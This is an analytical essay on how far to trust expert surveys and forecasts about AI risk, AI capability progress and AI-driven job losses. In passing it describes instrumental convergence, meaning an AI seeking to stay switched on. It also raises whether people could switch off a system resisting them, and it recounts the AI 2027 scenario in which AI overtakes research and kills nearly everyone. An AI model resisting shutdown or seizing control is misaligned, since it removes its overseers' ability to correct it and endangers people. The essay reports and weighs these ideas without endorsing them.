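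Their own survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, about 11% concerned malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Another 4% concerned keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and only 3% existential risk.

The two surveys can both be right. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance but worry more about misinformation because it is already happening. Still, most people who believed there was a 5% chance of everyone dying would presumably name it among their main worries. The open answers are therefore some evidence that researchers are not firmly committed to their 5% estimates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics, project leader Katja Grace also advises treating the numbers as rough estimates. She argues that they are worth collecting because people used to assume that nobody working in AI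 was worried, and even rough estimates are enough to refute that.

Asking experts about risks one at a time can raise the total risk their answers imply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. LEAP's experts were asked about a single event with a much lower threshold for deaths, and their answers imply only about a 15% chance by 2031. The risks in the first survey overlap, which lowers the 85% figure, and the two groups of experts were different. Still, it would be unwise to treat either figure as the settled opinion of experts.

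About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. If the other 85% all thought extinction nearly impossible, the true median would be close to zero. Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they did. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7.6% started the survey and about 4% gave usable answers.

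Grace's best evidence comes from researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so committed worriers are unlikely to have produced the overall figure. The match is also evidence against the idea that ignorance of the subject makes AI researchers either fearful or complacent.

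### Do the unworried know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for a link between experts' opinions and what they had read. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety.

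One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek certain other things, such as staying switched on, because they would help it reach that goal. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. Participants who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Another idea was "scalable oversight", which covers ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the participants who knew that idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

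The most worried participants, however, were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning ideas, so each side could cite Field's results to argue that the other is uninformed.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The correlation is too weak to support much of that argument, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. It also doesn't show that reading the literature makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the subject is silly. Similarly, people who can explain what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but their belief isn't evidence that astrology is true.

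The choice of concepts also matters. All four safety terms came from reviews of the AI safety literature, much of which starts from the premise that the danger is serious. If Field had asked about the history of failed predictions in AI, or about why firms take decades to adopt new machines, the sceptics might have appeared better informed.

About ten of the participants were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. They knew the terms and were worried, as one would expect of people who chose that career. In a sample this small, they could account for a good part of the correlation. Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

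A small experiment within the survey also counts against the idea that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Just 87 people continued past this stage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and people learn little from a few minutes' reading. But if unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, one might have expected Russell's text to change opinions more.

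### Feeling well informed

Field's participants rated their own familiarity, and nobody tested whether their ratings were accurate. Research on other sciences gives a reason to be careful with self-ratings.

Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed 2,051 British adults about genetics. Participants said how far they agreed that people exaggerate the benefits of genetic science and that those in charge of it cannot be trusted. They also rated their own understanding and answered 12 true-or-false questions. People with strong opinions, whether for or against genetic science, thought they understood it better than people in the middle did, but only those most in favour of it did better on the questions.

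The correlations between strength of opinion and self-rated understanding were modest, at 0.24 for trust and 0.30 for exaggeration, and the most hostile groups had only 47 and 29 people. But the results fit earlier work on genetically modified food and vaccines. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues also reported that, on several scientific issues, the people most opposed to the consensus tended to know the least and to think they knew the most.

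Fonseca and colleagues doubt that the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is itself disputed, is either necessary or sufficient to explain their results. Someone who overrates their own knowledge could just as easily become an enthusiast for genetic science as an opponent. And someone who holds one false belief, for instance that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes, can reason competently from it to the conclusion that those tomatoes are dangerous.

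The same test for AI would need people's opinions, their ratings of their own understanding, and a measure of their knowledge. Field's survey did not measure knowledge, but it had the other two. If opinions about AI followed the pattern that Fonseca and colleagues found, people certain of doom and people certain of safety would both think themselves well informed, and the measure of knowledge would show which of them were.

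Even then, it could not settle who was right about the future. Genetics has textbook answers to test people on. Researchers can likewise test whether someone knows how a language model learns from text, but there is no agreed answer on whether people will keep control of much more capable systems. So no one can yet say whether those who expect disaster are defying the evidence, like the opponents of vaccines, or are well informed, like the supporters of genetics.

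### Which experts?

All of these comparisons depend on who counts as an expert. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* recounts a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. The first group had probably thought more about the question, but they may also have chosen their field because they were worried.

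Eminent AI researchers also disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. As Alexander notes, Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%, Bengio has warned of a catastrophe, and LeCun says he isn't worried. Ignorance of how neural networks work is very unlikely to explain their disagreement.

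In 2019, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne coined the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts in one field passing judgement on questions in another where they lack expertise. Ballantyne also observed that trespassing is hard to avoid because many important questions belong to several fields. Predictions about the effects of AI also involve several fields. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, makes a related point about critics of AI safety in a passage that Field quotes. He writes that most AI researchers specialise in a branch such as computer vision, which does not make them experts on safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on security.

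An engineer who predicts mass unemployment is making a claim that is partly outside engineering. Suppose the engineer knows that AI will soon do 60% of a bookkeeper's work, so that one bookkeeper can serve two and a half times as many clients. If demand for bookkeeping stays the same, 60% of the jobs will go. If cheaper bookkeeping doubles demand, only 20% will go, and if demand triples, the number of jobs will rise by 20%. Engineers and bookkeepers can judge the 60%, but the forecast depends just as much on the change in demand, which is a question for economists.

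An economist who rules out catastrophe because earlier technologies did not cause one is going beyond their expertise too. It takes knowledge of computer science, security and biology to judge whether people could switch off a system that was trying to stop them, or whether AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen. A science writer who has covered several exaggerated scares knows something useful about how scares spread, but can't tell from that alone whether this one is exaggerated.

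The same applies to machine-learning researchers who predict extinction. Their training may help them judge how capable AI will become, but it gives them no special insight into how governments would respond to a dangerous system or what it would take for an attack to kill everyone.

A trespasser may still be right, because an outsider can have a good argument that the specialists have missed, and a question that crosses several fields may have no insiders. But trespassing changes how much weight to give someone's credentials. When a famous engineer forecasts 20% unemployment, the engineer's reputation supports the part about what the software can do, but separate evidence is needed for how employers and customers will act.

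Forecasting is a different kind of expertise, the skill of combining such parts into a probability. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel were not chosen for their knowledge of AI, yet they put the probability of a major harm event at 70%, close to the experts' 62%. This agreement makes the experts' figure slightly more credible, though both groups could be wrong for the same reasons.

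## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

In 2022, both superforecasters and experts expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. Half a century earlier, several founders of the field had predicted too much progress too soon. People who discount new forecasts because the famous early ones were too optimistic are overlooking the recent ones that underestimated progress.

### The early optimists

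Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 Good expected a machine that could outthink anyone by about 1994, give or take ten years. This later forecast shows overprecision, because Good had already had to move the date and still claimed to know it to within a decade.

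Some of the best-known examples are less damning in context. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original sources. Critics often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. He was therefore not predicting total unemployment, though he was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do.

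Another famous quotation may be invented. Darrach (1970), writing in Life magazine, quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot could explore the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Not everyone in the field shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The first two groups, nearly six in ten respondents, were too early, but the largest group could still be right.

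### Are experts any better than amateurs?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction was made. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala had expected this because people who predict when AI will arrive get almost no feedback.

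Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their data had no column recording who was an expert. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced a new breakdown.

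| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differed, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Researchers trying to build human-level AI were the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think a goal is far off choose to work on something else. The table does not show which group was the most accurate.

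Forecasters' preference for dates about 20 years away is harder to explain away. Such a date makes AI seem close enough to matter, but the forecaster is unlikely to be embarrassed soon. This is a good reason to distrust the number 20, but it is weak evidence about when AI will arrive, since people who repeat the same forecast every year could be wrong for decades and then right.

Pessimists have a poor early record too. In a talk about this research, Armstrong recalled the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped to come close to human-level AI with a few months' work. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus the most substantive early critic and suspects the critique would have been persuasive at the time. Dreyfus was right that the methods of the day would disappoint, but wrong if he meant AI in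 general.

### What the tournament's forecasters missed

The XPT, the 2022 tournament on existential risk, provides better evidence than a collection of old quotations, because all participants answered the same questions at about the same time and the organisers had written criteria for judging the answers. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results.

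On AI, the forecasters predicted scores on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). They also predicted when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, and the resulting Brier score if each outcome counts as a yes-or-no event.

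| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the worst possible score is 1. The experts did better on every question but still greatly underestimated AI's abilities. However, the same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

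Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that specialists also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Expecting rapid change made the AI specialists more accurate but the climate specialists less accurate, so it is hard to conclude that either group is good at forecasting technology in general.

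Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The forecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

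### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In August and September 2025, after the Olympiad result, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These problems are much harder than the Olympiad's. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of them in 2000 and offers a prize for each, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

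AI solved one about a year later. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

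If these proofs count, the median expert's forecasts score 0.81 for 2027, 0.64 for 2030 and 0.16 for 2040. The 2040 forecast scores best only because it allowed the most time. The experts disagreed widely, though. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, which scores 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Doubts about AI were only part of the reason for the low figures. Many of the doubters pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Anyone who thought the question required an award had good reason to put the chance by 2027 near zero, however capable they expected AI to be.

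Other doubters argued that language models could not produce the necessary new concepts, or that researchers would first have to invent an entirely different kind of AI. The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that "we're very far away" from AI saying anything serious about the problems. These arguments now look wrong. Many of the optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do it within a year and a half. The doubters mostly ignored this or dismissed it as company talk. OpenAI produced the solution instead, about 20 months after the statement, but people who took the statement seriously made better forecasts than those who didn't.

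LEAP's experts made a similar error about programming. In late 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their medians as 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast. However, the section had only 15 problems, so solving a few more raised the score sharply. As one reader pointed out, GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

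### Revised expectations, and a misreported one

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked again how important AI would be by 2040, a question from its first survey. Respondents answered on a ten-point scale with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

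The same survey asked for the first time about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all of their non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, an even chance that it would happen by 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5), below the 50% that the 2050 date alone suggests.

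AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. The panel predicted how long a software task AI would be able to do by then with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

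Forecasters should revise their views when they learn something, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year has a reason to choose it now. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates in the past five years. In the surveys by AI Impacts, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. This might reflect one big surprise, such as ChatGPT. If revisions continue in the same direction, that will suggest forecasters are responding to each surprise but failing to allow for future ones.

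LEAP also misdescribed one of its own results. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, pick each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. A predicted vote share can differ from a probability. An expert who expected a stubborn minority to call any progress rapid might answer 23% without thinking that rapid progress had a 23% chance. Another might give the same answer because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist would call it rapid, and otherwise expected nobody to.

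Readers pointed this out, and the institute had corrected the wording by early December 2025. The first version had also described the "slow" scenario as a plateau near current abilities, although AI in that scenario could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, which was well beyond its abilities in 2025.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 it is far better than people at everything. In one of the two endings, it kills nearly everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had written a similar forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares that forecast to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander,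 who writes the blog, was not a neutral judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*.

The AI 2027 scenario contains enough dates and numbers to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, which was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The forecast for OpenAI's annual revenue was closer, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. The authors also judged that they had been right to expect AI agents to be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They had been wrong to expect the leading company to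 be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and estimated that its actual lead was two months or less.

Other forecasters made similar errors that year. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* reviews a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. According to the AI Futures Project, the same respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

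Grading a scenario involves choices that can change the result. The 65% is an average across categories, such as revenue and computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lowest figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But it had dropped older predictions from the calculation, including its poor predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress was catching up with the scenario. The project also acknowledged that the scenario was clearly wrong in predicting that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, since there was no sign of this.

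An outsider reached a broadly similar verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker One Year of Predictions vs Reality* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg who admires the scenario, sorts 53 of its claims and finds 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Four were behind, 13 were only beginning to show evidence either way, and nine were not yet testable. The success rate is therefore 51% for all claims, 61% for testable claims, or 87% for claims with a clear verdict.

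The scenario was also faster than its authors' best guesses. It had AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but Eli Lifland, one of the authors, thought 2030 more likely. The authors moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong about the date, but this will be only weak evidence against forecasters who gave that date less than an even chance.

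### A sceptic's record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, argued in a March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, that making them bigger might already be bringing diminishing returns. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 a year later. However, the essay gave no date or measure for the limit it predicted, so a defender can always say that the limit is still to come.

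Marcus was much more precise two months later. Elon Musk had said it would be surprising if AGI did not arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. In an open letter, Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
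- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed at least three. He did not take the bet, but the list is a better forecast than most on either side of the debate, because it has a deadline and defines what would count as losing.

The last item on Marcus's list already looks shaky. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, although the proof was new rather than translated from a journal. His prediction about the cook looks much safer. The others depend on words like "reliably", and few human programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug. Marcus could be wrong about mathematics and still win the bet.

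Marcus, a sceptic, did well on a shorter-term forecast. At the start of 2025, he predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year but that the agents would remain far from reliable. The more alarmist *AI 2027* made almost the same prediction a few months later, and its authors graded it correct. Marcus and *AI 2027* disagreed about what would happen after 2025.

### Capability and danger

Someone who underestimates what AI can do may not have underestimated how dangerous it is. The chance of a disaster depends on two things, which one can multiply:

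chance of disaster = chance that AI gains a dangerous ability × chance of disaster if it does.

Unexpectedly fast AI progress can make forecasters more worried about disaster without showing which of them is right about the danger. Suppose Ana gives AI a 50% chance of gaining some dangerous ability by 2050 and a 2% chance of causing a disaster if it does, for an overall risk of 1%. Ben puts those chances at 20% and 25%, for an overall risk of 5%. If AI gains the ability next year, Ana will have been the better forecaster of AI progress. But unless the news changes their other estimates, Ana should now put the risk of disaster at 2% and Ben at 25%.

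The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. The accuracy measure covered all 38 questions, including those on hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so the finding doesn't show whether the people who were best at forecasting AI were more worried about it. But it doesn't support citing the Olympiad result as proof that the more alarmed forecasters are right about extinction, or the superforecasters' general record as proof that those forecasters are wrong.

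Ana and Ben might also have reason to revise the second number. Faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, which would raise the number. But faster progress might also help defenders, who can use AI to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them, and that would lower it.

Particular dangers can also arrive sooner or later than general ability. The Hamburg consultant found that most of the capabilities in *AI 2027* were behind schedule but several of the risks were early. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software about a year before AI gains a comparable skill in the scenario. But one of the scenario's authors acknowledged that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts, a blog that assessed the scenario.

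Marcus thinks people overrate language models, but he also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful ones, and asked the US Senate to regulate them. These positions are consistent, because even a weak system can do a great deal of harm if it makes unpredictable mistakes and people trust it to run something important.

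## How have predictions of mass unemployment fared?

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, but people who predicted mass unemployment have so far overestimated how many jobs would be lost and how soon. Both mistakes are possible because a machine that can do a task puts people out of work only if employers adopt it, it can do enough of the job, and demand for the cheaper product doesn't grow enough to keep the workers busy.

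### The 47% figure

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of being automated by computers. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged, for each of 70 occupations, whether machines could do the work. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm to relate those judgements to nine features of a job, such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity it takes, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted occupations above 70% as high risk.

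The figure therefore measures exposure, the share of people whose work machines might be able to do, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. But many people repeated the number as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

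Frey and Osborne's paper would have been a very bad forecast of job losses. The number of Americans in work rose by about 17 million between 2013 and 2023. The number of accountants and auditors grew, even though the paper's algorithm gave their work a 94% chance of being automatable. Telemarketers, at 99%, did decline steeply, so the ranking had some value. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues call Frey and Osborne's paper the standard baseline for classifying occupations by their exposure to automation, which is closer to its intended use.

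Even as a measure of exposure, the 47% figure depended heavily on method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, using surveys of what individual workers did. People with the same job title do different things, and many in occupations rated high-risk spent part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate. Measured this way, 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

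### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still compete for radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

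Hinton was partly right about the technology. American regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, and some detect their target conditions as well as specialists do. But a typical product detects only a few conditions on one kind of image, and radiologists spend much of their time on other work, such as advising doctors and supervising scans. Demand for scans has also grown. Hinton told The New York Times that his 2016 remark had been too broad and that he had meant only image reading. He said he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, though nobody can check the claim about direction without a new date.

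The advice could have done harm. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if training programmes had closed in 2016, hospitals would have begun to run short of them in about 2021, whatever the software could do by then.

### Amodei's warning and its revisions

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Like the 47% figure, the claim about jobs was exaggerated when others repeated it. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview, says Amodei predicted the loss of half of all jobs within a couple of years.

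Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why...*, traces how Amodei's position changed. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. The word "general" matters because when a machine replaces one skill, workers can move to jobs that need another, but a general substitute could do those jobs too.

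By May 2026 Amodei was less gloomy. He suggested that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. This argument relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. As with the bookkeepers whose software does most of their work, everyone keeps their job only if demand grows as much as output per worker, in this case tenfold. Lichtenberg adds that markets need time to adjust, but Amodei has repeatedly said that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind.

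In June, Amodei went back to warning that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. A person can consistently believe that AI might multiply everyone's output and that it might make many people unemployable. But Amodei gave no probability for either outcome, so readers cannot tell whether his forecast changed twice in two months or only his emphasis did.

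Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was clearer about having changed his mind. He had predicted in 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would go. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports that in May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong", because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He also admitted to roughly the same mistake as Hinton, saying that he and his executives had been right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effect on white-collar work.

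Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* notes that the softer statements came amid rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic would soon sell shares to the public, and as public hostility to AI was growing. Anthropic did file to go public that October. But the timing is weak evidence of a motive, because an executive who had only looked at the unemployment figures would also have softened in the spring of 2026. A motive tied to the listing also fits Amodei badly, since he went back to warning of job losses in June, before the listing. In the same week as Altman's admission, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah said at a Vatican conference that there was a "real possibility" of AI displacing labour on a very large scale.

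Some people who dismiss the danger of mass unemployment also have investments in AI companies. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he doesn't believe "all the jobs are going to go away" and that people who build AI lose perspective because they are so close to it.

### A contrary finding from inside Anthropic

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an analysis of the company's 18 months of research on jobs. He found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market as a whole. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there was about one job opening for every unemployed person.

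A national average could hide rising unemployment in particular occupations, so McCrory also compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Claude to automate. Unemployment had not worsened among the most exposed workers relative to the least exposed. If AI were already replacing office workers on the scale Amodei warned of, the two groups' unemployment rates should have begun to diverge.

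McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. Every occupation in the US Labor Department's database of job tasks included at least one task that Claude could not handle. People who knew a subject well also got better results from Claude and recovered better from its mistakes, which suggests that it often adds to a worker's skill rather than replacing it.

An AI company's economist has an incentive to find that AI doesn't harm workers, although this finding also embarrassed McCrory's own chief executive. The comparison also leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because the government assigns unemployed people to occupations by their last job. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners, some of the harm would not appear as unemployment in the exposed occupations. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers in these occupations had weakened over the past year.

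### The American labour market by November 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That rate was slightly lower than when Amodei gave the warning, though payrolls had stopped growing.

The best evidence of harm concerns young workers. In a 2025 study that Karger and colleagues review, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Wages in those occupations rose, which is consistent with companies keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

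However, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, and it was no larger at the companies that had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect those companies to have cut back most, so something else may have reduced hiring in the same occupations. Other figures also suggest a cause other than AI. Axios cites Stanford researchers who found that the rise in unemployment since 2023 had been mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on the jobs site Indeed were up more than 18% in a year, while openings overall were down 4.3%.

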